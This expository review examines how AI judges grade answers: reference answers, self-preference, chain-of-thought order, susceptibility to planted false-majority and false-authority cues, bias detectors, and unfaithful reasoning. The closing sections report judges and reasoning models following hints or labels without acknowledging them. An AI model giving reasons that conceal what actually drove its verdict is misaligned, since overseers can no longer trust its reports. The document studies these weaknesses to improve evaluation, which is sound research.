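The easiest way to get a reference answer is to have the judge write it. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then grade other models' answers to the same questions as correct or incorrect. With ordinary chain of thought, whether a model knew an answer was only weakly linked to how well it graded that question, although they had expected models to grade well when they knew the answer.

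The measure is a partial correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and grading someone else's answer to it correctly, controlling for whether that answer was right. The control is necessary because the share of answers the judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Such leniency makes any judge look accurate on easy questions, where most answers are right.

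With chain of thought, none of the 33 correlations on three representative datasets exceeded 0.5. When each judge was given its own earlier answer as a reference, 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5, and the average correlation rose by about 0.35.

A higher correlation is not the same as better grading, as a simple model shows. Let a judge with a single-answer question pass an answer only if it matches the judge's own. The judge is right on a share *g* of questions, a share *a* of the graded answers are right, and *c* is the chance that a wrong answer happens to match the judge's wrong answer. If being right is independent between the two models,

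share of correct verdicts = g + (1 − g)(1 − a)(1 − c)

The judge's verdicts are all correct on questions it can answer correctly itself. On the rest, it fails every right answer and passes any wrong answer that matches its own, so with *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3, only 28% of its verdicts are correct. Overall, a judge that answers 90% of the questions correctly would still give the correct verdict 93% of the time, but one that answers 40% correctly would do so only 57% of the time.

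Real judges follow their references less rigidly, but the pattern is similar. On MMLU Pro, a test of academic knowledge, references that judges wrote themselves beat chain of thought only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to differ on other datasets. The method also helps little on questions at the edge of a judge's ability. In *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o wrote its own reference before comparing two answers, but chose the correct one in only 56.6% of the benchmark's difficult pairs.

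In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) separated the questions a judge can answer from those it can't. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and each question took about an hour to write and check. Human experts then graded 1,200 answers by six models to these questions and to 40 from MT-Bench. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts when picking the correct answer from a pair, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

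| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Grading against its own reference answer helped GPT-4o on questions it could answer correctly and seemed to hurt on questions it could not. Even if the questions it got wrong were harder to grade, that can't be the main reason, because a human reference restored most of the agreement. With human references, even Qwen 2.5 7B could outperform GPT-4o without them when grading the same answers.

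Using a judge's own references also made self-preference worse. A judge's wrong answer will usually match its own wrong reference, so *c* in the formula above is close to 1 and nearly every mistake passes. Krumdick and colleagues found that, with every kind of reference, judges wrongly passed their own answers more often than other models'. The gap was especially large when judges used their own references or none, and human references narrowed it.

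### Wrong references

A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited the human references to give a wrong final answer while keeping the same style. They then compared several kinds of reference, averaging results over five judges on questions that GPT-4o answers correctly.

| Reference | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by humans | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed as correct by humans | 0.61 |
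| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The unrelated references did no clear harm, so the damage comes from plausible errors rather than from irrelevant text in the prompt. The margins of error for human references and confirmed GPT-4o references overlap. A developer can therefore save effort by having a model write the references, as long as someone checks them.

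Such errors also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

A judge that followed the edited references faithfully would have rejected almost every answer, but the judges passed some. Most of these passes were mistakes, such as wrongly claiming that an answer agreed with the reference, though occasionally a judge noticed the error in the reference and overruled it. Being willing to do this is a problem when the reference is right and the judge is wrong. In other experiments, researchers replaced the correct name in a reference with an incorrect one and found that judges tend to rely on what they learned in training when it conflicts with the reference. Common changes to the prompt did not solve this.

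Developers want a judge to follow good references and reject bad ones, but it can do so only if it can answer the question correctly without the reference. For questions it can't answer, someone else has to check the reference.

### Valid answers that differ from the reference

A correct reference can still mislead if the judge treats its choices as requirements, which may be one reason Zhang's reference-side judges rejected so many model-written answers. This can happen with style as well as content. If the author of the reference likes bullet points and cautious phrasing, a judge that looks for resemblance will reward both, which biases it toward models that write like the author.

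Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose RevisEval, which adapts the reference to the answer under evaluation. The judge then compares an unusually structured answer with a reference closer to its approach, and should penalize it less for differences that don't matter. But the adapted reference may carry over an error from the answer. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4 write its own solution before seeing any answers.

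*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed evidence on whether human-written references remove a judge's favoritism towards its own style. Twelve multimodal models, which read images as well as text, wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions as references and once without.

The researchers first put all judges on a common scale. They then calculated how many standard deviations each model's score for its own captions was above the average score from all 12 judges.

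| Judge | Self-preference without references | Self-preference with references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 1.09 | 2.16 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.86 | 2.62 |

All 12 models favored themselves in both settings. References reduced the score for four of the judges in the table and clearly raised it for four others.

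The increases may overstate the change in self-preference. If references make the judges agree more, the standard deviation shrinks, and the same small advantage for a judge's own captions produces a larger score. A single unusual judge can also distort the result. Qwen2.5-VL's score rises from 0.49 to 0.93 when LLaVA-1.5, which gave Qwen's captions very low scores, is left out. So references may not have made Gemini 2.5 Pro more partial in absolute terms, but they did not reliably remove self-preference.

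On the finance questions, by contrast, human references narrowed the gap. This may be because a worked solution shows whether an answer is right, while a human caption of about 11 words leaves most of the picture undescribed, so a judge can still rely largely on its own preferences.

### Principles that allow several answers

Many principles in a constitution leave room for more than one good answer. For example, a user might ask whether to take the car keys from their 84-year-old father, who wants to keep driving although his eyesight is failing. A good answer could put the father's independence first and suggest an eye test and a frank talk, or put other people's safety first and suggest that he stop driving until he has had the test.

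A developer could write a reference for each position. The table gives invented similarity scores, from 0 to 1, for three answers.

| Answer | Similarity to the independence-first reference | Similarity to the safety-first reference | Average | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advice that puts safety first | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Vague advice with a little of both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
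| Puts independence first, but claims that poor eyesight doesn't matter on short trips | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.8 |

With only the independence-first reference, the false answer wins and the good safety-first answer comes last. Averaging over both references favors the vague answer, because it is moderately close to both. Scoring each answer against its closest reference favors the clear answer, but the false one still comes second. The judge should therefore first use the references as an answer key to reject the false claim about eyesight, and only then compare each remaining answer with its closest reference.

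There is little evidence on how well judges would do this. Shi and colleagues tried using three references on four of their datasets. With all three in the prompt, asking for the best match to any one reference gave 74.8% accuracy and asking for overall similarity gave 76.2%, both slightly below the 77.0% for RefMatch with a single reference. Comparing the answers with each reference separately and taking a majority vote gave 77.9%. But the references were different models' attempts at the same task, not statements of different values, and the team had left brainstorming and open questions out of one dataset, partly because they are subjective. A majority vote would also be a poor rule for values, because if two of three references put independence first, the answer that put safety first would always lose.

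A reference answer can settle the facts, show which warnings an answer needs, or illustrate a polite refusal. It can't establish whether independence matters more than safety, so its writer has to choose, and a judge that grades answers by their resemblance to the reference will treat that choice as the only acceptable one.

A reference answer settles which principle takes priority for one question, and people can read and dispute that choice, whereas the weighting behind a holistic verdict is hidden. But as with checklists, a model will usually have to write the references for training, and its reading of the constitution then becomes the standard unless people review what it writes.

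## Reasoning before the verdict

Asking the judge to reason before it decides needs no outside material, unlike a reference answer, which someone has to obtain and check. In the sore-throat example, the judge would work through what each answer advises about the leftover pills before picking the better one. Reasoning judges do this by default, in a long chain of thought.

### Why the order matters

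A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Call the prompt *x*, the reasoning *r* and the verdict *v*. The two possible orders are then

verdict first: draw *v* from P(*v* | *x*), then *r* from P(*r* | *x*, *v*)

reasoning first: draw *r* from P(*r* | *x*), then *v* from P(*v* | *x*, *r*)

When the verdict comes first, it doesn't depend on the explanation *r*, because the judge hasn't written *r* yet. If the judge's first impression favors the long, friendly answer about the sore throat, its explanation can only describe or defend that choice. When the explanation comes first, the judge may write that the long answer suggests trying the pills, and that sentence is part of its input when it picks a winner.

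*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) made this argument against the judging prompts of the time, which had the model give its conclusion before its explanation. The paper proposed a prompt that had the model give evidence before scores.

Whether a judge writes its reasons before or after the score can change the score a lot. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 graded 25 sets of dialogues chosen for flaws such as repetition or contradictions. It gave an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. Because the dialogues were flawed, the lower scores may have been more accurate, so the result does not show that reasoning first improves accuracy.

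*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation and asked only for a verdict. On easy comparisons, most judges became less consistent. On hard ones, weaker judges often got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

When a judge answers several criteria in one reply, its explanation of the first verdict comes before the second verdict and can influence it. The order within the reply matters less for a model with a built-in thinking mode, because the model reasons before it begins its visible reply. Even when reasoning comes first, it may not determine the verdict, as the next section discusses.

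### Chain of thought in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues already tried this in 2022, when they used a model to label pairs of answers by harmlessness. In the basic version, the labelling model read a conversation, one principle and two answers marked (A) and (B), and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each letter. If it gave (A) 70%, the label was 0.7. These soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

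For the chain-of-thought version, the team used a model trained to be helpful, which wrote better reasoning, and added the phrase "Let's think step-by-step". On 438 test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, reasoning made larger models significantly more accurate. Averaging the probabilities from five chains of thought raised accuracy slightly further.

But the reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer. This made the next token almost certain, so the label came out near 0 or 1 even when the choice was close. The team therefore clamped the labels to between 40% and 60%. A looser clamp, between 20% and 80%, had helped only slightly. Without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

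The arithmetic of a standard preference model suggests why. Such a model gives each answer a score, and a difference of *d* between two scores implies a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)) that the first answer is better. To match a label *p*, the difference has to be

*d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A label of 0.6 corresponds to a target score difference of 0.41, a label of 0.8 to 1.39, a label of 0.99 to 4.6, and a label of exactly 1 to an infinite difference. Overconfident labels therefore push scores far apart, so a model trained on those scores gets more reward for exaggerating whatever the preference model scores highly.

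After clamping, a flagrant violation and a borderline case both count as 60%. Sampling several chains of thought and averaging their results would preserve the difference. If four of five chains favor (A), the average is about 80%, whereas a single chain would have given nearly 100% or nearly 0%. But sampling five chains takes five times as much computation for every label, and the team had about 183,000 labels to produce.

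Reasoning made little difference to the trained assistant. Crowdworkers found the version trained with reasoning slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

Judges that give numeric scores have the same problem. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared using the judge's most likely score with averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.45, an 8 with 0.40 and a 9 with 0.15, and gives another a 7 with 0.5, a 6 with 0.4 and a 5 with 0.1. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.7 and 6.4.

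Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was consistently better than using a single score. But after a chain of thought, the judge puts nearly all the probability on one number, so the average adds little. Removing the reasoning often improved the results, in one case by 6.5 percentage points. Developers who can read the probabilities therefore lose information about the judge's uncertainty when it reasons first.

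### Thinking switched on and off

The cleanest comparisons use the same model with and without reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which have an optional thinking mode. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better, and saw each pair in both orders.

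The team also tried to improve the judges that gave verdicts without thinking first. It gave them seven labelled examples, a rubric, or a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or it had them judge several times and combined the verdicts. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy with each method and the computation used relative to a plain prompt.

| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
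|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| Combined repeat verdicts | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 percentage points for less than twice the computation. Reference answers came second with 6.2 points, though the computation reported for them seems to leave out the work of writing them. Combining repeat verdicts added less than a point, so most of the judge's errors were not random.

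Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code, where the judge can check each step, and on hard chat, where the worse answer often looks attractive. On hard chat, it corrected 22.5% of all verdicts and turned 4.0% from right to wrong. On ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, a difference that hardly justifies the extra reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found a similar pattern and suggests switching reasoning on only for tasks that need checking. In the failure cases it describes, the judge's reasoning brought in considerations irrelevant to the task.

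Safety was the exception. Thinking reached only 87.7% there, below the rubric (95.3%), the seven examples and the reference answer. Jayarao and colleagues argue that whether an assistant should refuse a request depends on a policy, and a judge can't work out someone else's policy by thinking harder. Constitutions are policies too, so a judge that hasn't been told how the developer ranks honesty against kindness will reason from its own ranking.

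The size of the rubric's lead is less certain. The team wrote a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench. Some safety parts contain only requests a model should refuse, and others contain only harmless requests it should answer, so a rubric written for one part can reveal what kind of answer is right. The lead also disappeared in the smallest model, which scored 44.0% with the rubric and 48.1% with thinking, both below chance. The published results don't include a judge that had both a rubric and thinking, the combination most developers would want.

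The researchers then added irrelevant cues to 1,000 pairs and measured how often the 4B model's verdict stayed the same.

| Change | Same verdict without thinking | Same verdict with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Author named as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Author assigned to a demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
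| Irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Every average improved with thinking, but the gains were uneven. On mathematics and code, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 76.4% without thinking to 96.4% with it. This category alone accounted for almost two-thirds of the average gain in position consistency. With author names, consistency fell slightly in two of the four categories, from 85.7% to 83.7% on hard chat and from 97.7% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The average for author names still rose, mainly because mathematics and code gained 10 points.

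Some of the improvement probably comes from less random error. The judges sampled their replies with some randomness, and nobody repeated the unchanged prompts to see how many verdicts would have changed anyway. The sentence about the animal shelter can serve as a rough baseline instead. Without thinking, the majority claim changed 2.6 more verdicts per 100 than that sentence did, and with thinking it changed 2.0 more. By this measure, thinking made the judge more consistent but barely reduced the specific effect of the majority claim. The comparison is imperfect because the animal shelter sentence praises the assistant and might sway a judge too.

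These are also very small models, and only the 4B model was tested for bias. At 0.6B, thinking did not raise accuracy above 50% on hard chat or safety, so a judge needs some ability before reasoning helps. But the accuracy gain extends beyond English. Across 23 languages, thinking raised the 4B model's average from 75.6% to 84.5%.

### Matched pairs of larger models

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested two pairs of much larger models. The first pair is DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family. The second is Llama 3.3-70B and R1-70b, which is the same Llama model after further training to imitate R1's reasoning. The match is looser than with Qwen, because the models in each pair differ in their training as well as in whether they reason.

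In one experiment, the judges compared answers from four datasets of human preferences and were falsely told that most people favored the worse answer. In another, they answered ten-option multiple-choice questions, and the prompt attached a false claim of authority to a wrong option. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasons) | Llama 3.3-70B | R1-70b (reasons) |
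|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, Emerton-DPO | 45 | 36 | 56 | 44 |
| False majority, Orca-DPO | 36 | 17 | 32 | 35 |
| False majority, Py-DPO | 30 | 16 | 30 | 12 |
| False majority, Truthy-DPO | 19 | 13 | 28 | 20 |
| False authority, mathematics | 27 | 3 | 12 | 19 |
| False authority, chemistry | 31 | 13 | 20 | 2 |
| False authority, history | 18 | 17 | 17 | 32 |
| False authority, psychology | 12 | 12 | 6 | 26 |

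When judges were shown majority claims, R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four preference datasets, and R1-70b lost less than Llama on three, although Wang and colleagues conclude from their tests that reasoning models are no more robust than others to such claims. R1's accuracy on Emerton-DPO still fell from 73% to 37%, well below chance. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, lost only 4 to 11 points across the four datasets, so the choice of model can matter more than whether it reasons.

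R1 resisted false authority much better than V3 in mathematics and chemistry, where a judge can often calculate the answer, but no better in history or psychology, where reasoning can't supply a missing fact. R1-70b lost more accuracy than ordinary Llama in three of the four subjects, falling from 61% to 29% in history. Imitating a reasoning model's style evidently doesn't guarantee the same resistance to bias.

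On a chemistry question, R1's reasoning began with the correct judgment, then dropped it in favor of the cited source. A long chain of thought gives a judge more chances to revise its first judgment, whether that judgment was wrong or right.

Small differences in this table mean little, because the same judges' scores on the tests without false claims varied a good deal between experiments. V3 got 54% on Emerton-DPO in one experiment and 70% in two others, and R1-70b got 37% in mathematics in one and 57% in another. R1's consistent advantage on the preference datasets is more convincing than any single number.

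*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to various biases than comparable models without reasoning. But judges in general were still strongly influenced by length, position and attractive presentation.

### Text that looks like reflection

Wang and colleagues also found that the DeepSeek judges favored the second of two answers. On Emerton-DPO, R1 picked the better answer 85% of the time when it came second and 60% when it came first. Their explanation is that reasoning models learn from text in which long deliberation leads to a conclusion, so the models may treat the first answer as a step toward the conclusion and the second as the conclusion itself.

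Researchers inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers that AI judges were comparing. The phrase has no bearing on the quality of either answer, yet it shifted the judges further towards the second one. The researchers call this superficial reflection bias.

The preference for the second answer does not seem to come from reasoning itself, since V3 showed a similar preference without writing a long chain of thought. On Emerton-DPO, V3's accuracy was 93% when the better answer came second and 39% when it came first. The researchers suspect that the preference comes from training data the DeepSeek models share. Reasoning may even have weakened the preference, since the accuracy gap between the two positions was smaller for R1 than for V3 on all four datasets.

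In this experiment, the phrase appeared between the answers, so the results don't show what happens when an answer itself contains such language. That case matters more in practice because many models now write answers full of apparent second thoughts.

### Reasoning and rubrics in general-purpose judges

Soumik compared nine ways to run a judge, with five widely used models. The methods included a plain prompt, a five-criterion rubric, step-by-step reasoning, and a combination of rubric and reasoning. In the combined method, the judge saw the answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The table shows how often each judge matched human verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

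| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Rubric and reasoning, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Reasoning alone produced a significant gain only for Claude, and the rubric alone produced no significant gain for any judge. Combining the two helped Claude, Gemini Flash and Llama, but Llama's gain was no longer significant after Soumik corrected for making 20 comparisons. Claude's gain from reasoning alone stayed significant after that correction in a regression but not in a simpler paired test. With 400 pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least about 4 or 5 points, so it may have missed smaller benefits.

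These results are weaker evidence about checklists than they might appear. The judge scored the five criteria, but its verdict did not have to follow from those scores. The plain prompt also asked for some reasoning, though not for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it replies regardless of the prompt, which may be why asking it to reason changed almost nothing.

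Claude's improvement may come more from calling fewer ties than from being less biased. Under the plain prompt, Claude called 24% of the pairs ties. The human verdicts had the same share of ties, but probably often on different pairs. When Claude reasoned first, its share fell to 4%, while the other four judges called few ties even under the plain prompt. Reasoning made Claude pick a winner more often, much as it had pushed the labels in Constitutional AI towards 0 or 1.

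On LLMBar, where the worse answers are superficially appealing, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. The other four judges gained at most 4 points, none of them significantly. The rubric lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%, though this drop was not significant after the correction either.

Reasoning before the verdict reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, on a scale where 0 is neutral. But it shifted four of the five judges towards longer answers. GPT-4o changed most, from −0.04 to +0.26, followed by Claude (−0.12 to +0.06), Gemini Flash (+0.24 to +0.32) and Llama (+0.44 to +0.46). Gemini Pro stayed at +0.40. The test used only 50 pairs, so Llama's increase amounts to a single verdict and GPT-4o's to about 15.

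This seems to contradict the Qwen experiment, in which thinking made verdicts more stable when the worse answer grew longer. The results probably differ because the longer answer there was wrong on questions with checkable solutions, and reasoning helped the judge find the mistake. In Soumik's experiment, both answers had the same factual content, so there was no mistake to find. A judge that lists the merits of each answer will tend to find more of them in the longer one. Reasoning may therefore keep a judge from preferring a longer answer that is wrong, but not one that is only padded.

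Soumik also rechecked older findings. When both answers were identical, no judge preferred either position by more than 0.04, in line with the small effects Lukassen and colleagues measured in recent judges. The idea that judges always prefer longer answers no longer holds either.

The test with identical answers is easy, however, because the judge only has to notice that they are the same. When Soumik counted a win on MT-Bench only if the judge picked the same answer in both orders, ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o, so at least a tenth of their verdicts depended on the order or on chance. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the answers were swapped, compared with 32.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Both figures include random changes, so they may overstate the bias.

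Requiring a judge to give the same verdict in both answer orders lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama on LLMBar by 6.5 to 11.1 points, because it turned many correct verdicts into ties.

### Checking the verdict for bias

A developer can also ask the judge to look for bias in its own judgment, most simply by adding an instruction. Wang and colleagues told judges to reflect on their reasoning, check whether it was biased and adjust it if so. The instruction named no particular bias, which is useful when a developer doesn't know which biases to expect. They compared this instruction with a prompt that warned against four specific biases and with five worked examples for each bias.

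| Accuracy with a false claim in the prompt, average of five judges | No help | Self-reflection | Specific warnings | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, Truthy-DPO | 47% | 57% | 66% | 74% |
| False majority, chemistry | 50% | 58% | 48% | 54% |
| False authority, Truthy-DPO | 64% | 65% | 66% | 78% |
| False authority, chemistry | 39% | 55% | 53% | 51% |

Self-reflection did best on chemistry, where the judge has something to recheck, and the worked examples did best on preferences. None of the three methods made much difference to position bias.

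The researchers describe self-reflection as particularly effective for reasoning models, but the evidence for this is weak. In the chemistry test of false authority, the two reasoning models gained 9 and 22 points with self-reflection, and the other three models gained 6, 14 and 28. Some of the gains may not come from reduced bias. When R1 reflected on its reasoning, it scored 92% in chemistry despite a false majority claim, compared with 76% in the same experiment with no claim and no reflection. The instruction to reflect may make a judge more careful in general, and part of the difference may be noise.

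Another approach gives the job of finding bias to a separate model. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, built a Reasoning-based Bias Detector, which works with any judge, including one that the developer cannot retrain:

1. The judge gives its verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict, the judge's name and the definitions of four biases. It writes an analysis and ends with yes or no, depending on whether it considers the verdict biased.
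3. If the detector says no, the verdict stands.
4. If it says yes, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. The cycle repeats until the detector is satisfied or reaches a fixed limit.

To train the detector, the team took questions with a known best answer and altered them in ways that might bias the judge. For the length test, they cut the correct solution to a mathematics problem down to its final number but kept the full working in the wrong solution. For the majority test, they added a statement to the prompt that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. For the tone test, they made the correct option sound sad or frustrated and the wrong ones cheerful. For the order test, they swapped the positions of the two answers.

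A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right on the original and wrong on the altered version. A larger reasoning model then wrote an analysis of each verdict. The team kept the 1,670 analyses that reached the correct conclusion and used them to train detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results with the 8B detector.

| Test | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Average gain, eight judges |
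|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 71.6% to 91.2% | 20.2% to 92.0% | 37.2 points |
| Majority | 51.8% to 58.8% | 34.6% to 54.0% | 9.9 points |
| Tone | 82.4% to 85.2% | 64.4% to 86.6% | 8.5 points |
| Order (share right both ways) | 54.4% to 61.0% | 34.6% to 43.4% | 7.2 points |

The team's headline figure is an average accuracy gain of 18.5 points across the first three tests, but it would be about 9 without the length test. That test is also an odd measure of verbosity bias, because the longer answer contains working rather than padding, while the shorter one is only a number. A reader might reasonably prefer the longer answer until they check the result.

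In the first three tests, the tempting answer is always wrong. A detector could therefore do well by objecting whenever the judge sides with the longer answer, the majority or the cheerful tone, without examining the content. Yang and colleagues found that detectors trained only on the yes-or-no labels did take such shortcuts, for example by treating shorter answers as better. Training on the full analyses was meant to prevent this, but only a test in which the majority is sometimes right could show whether it did.

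Llama 3.1 8B's results leave room for doubt. With the detector's help, it picked the correct answer in 92.0% of the altered problems, where that answer was a bare number, but it was right on both the original and altered versions of only 44.0% of the problems. It was therefore right on at most 52% of the originals, where both answers showed their working. Either the detector had learned to favor the short answer, or it solved the problem itself and passed the result to the judge. The second is plausible because the detector is a reasoning model and the problems are elementary.

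In that case, the detector acts more as a second opinion on the question than as a check for bias. Another experiment supports this view. GPT-4o's accuracy on the length test rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it received only the warning that its verdict was biased, and to 91.2% with the full analysis, which compares the two answers. The detector also improved Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on a new set of factual questions from 71.2% to 79.6%, although the detector's examples of length bias had all come from mathematics.

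The 8B detector adds about 6.6 seconds and a quarter of a cent to each verdict. The 14B version correctly recognized whether a verdict was biased 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Missed biases and false alarms both matter, since a false alarm can lead the judge to abandon a correct verdict.

How the judge reconsiders also makes a difference. When Yin and colleagues used the 8B detector, or the judge itself, as a critic, they prompted the judge to treat the critic's analysis as a reference, rely on its own judgment, and answer with only a letter. Any written reasoning behind the new verdict therefore came from the critic, and a critic that overlooks the bias gives the judge a reason to keep its mistake.

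*Chain-of-Models* (2026) has a different model audit the judge's written reasoning, on the grounds that checking the output alone misses some biased errors. The second model may not share the judge's weaknesses, but it can only catch a bias that shows in the reasoning. A judge swayed by a majority claim may justify its verdict by accuracy and clarity without mentioning the majority.

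## Whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

A judge that writes out its reasoning first can still reach a verdict that doesn't depend on that reasoning. Suppose the judge in the sore-throat example writes that the long answer is warmer and more complete, and then picks it. The analysis may have led to that choice, or the judge may have favoured the long answer as soon as it read the prompt and the analysis only justified that preference.

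### What each explanation predicts

An AI judge's reasoning may produce its verdict, justify a verdict that is already settled, or do some of each. Experimenters can try to tell these apart by adding an irrelevant cue, cutting the reasoning short, or editing it.

| Experiment | Reasoning computes the verdict | Reasoning justifies a settled verdict | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant cue | Verdict changes only if the cue changes the reasoning | Verdict can change, and the reasons change to fit it | Verdict can change either way |
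| Cut or omit the reasoning | Verdict often changes | Verdict stays the same | Verdict changes on some pairs, probably the hard ones |
| Edit the reasoning to favor the other answer | Verdict follows the edit | Verdict ignores the edit | Verdict follows the edit some of the time |

Adding a cue is the easiest experiment to run, but it is a poor way to tell whether the stated reasons drive the verdict. If a label dates an answer to 1950, the judge may look harder for outdated claims, list more faults, and reject the answer because of them. In that case the stated reasons did drive the verdict, even though they never mention the label that influenced them. A cue test can show that the stated reasons are incomplete, but an experimenter has to cut or edit them to find out whether they affect the verdict.

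Researchers studying question answering raised the problem that a model's stated reasons may not drive its answer before researchers studying AI judges did. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased models towards a particular answer and found that the models rationalized that answer in their chains of thought without mentioning the manipulation. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted hints in prompts for reasoning models, which often followed a hint but rarely acknowledged it in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that models sometimes ignore their chain of thought when they give the final answer.

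### Labels that judges follow but do not mention

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran a cue test on judges. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of questions and long explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Below each pair they added a sentence about each text, for example that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. Then they swapped these labels and changed nothing else. The table shows how often each judge chose the first text.

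| Judge and texts | First text labelled new, second old | First text labelled old, second new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% |

Labels describing the author also affected GPT-4o's choices. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as an expert's and the second as coming from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. With 100 pairs per test, chance could explain the smallest shifts but not a shift of 30 points.

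No explanation mentioned a label. The judges gave reasons such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

However, the prompt had the judge give its choice before its reason, so the reasons could not have produced the verdicts, and the experiment did not test whether reasoning first would have helped. The prompt also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity and to explain why its chosen response was better, which encourages it to list merits. A date can also be relevant. An explanation of genetics from 1950 could well be out of date, and a judge could fairly count that against it, but the judge should then say so in its reasons.

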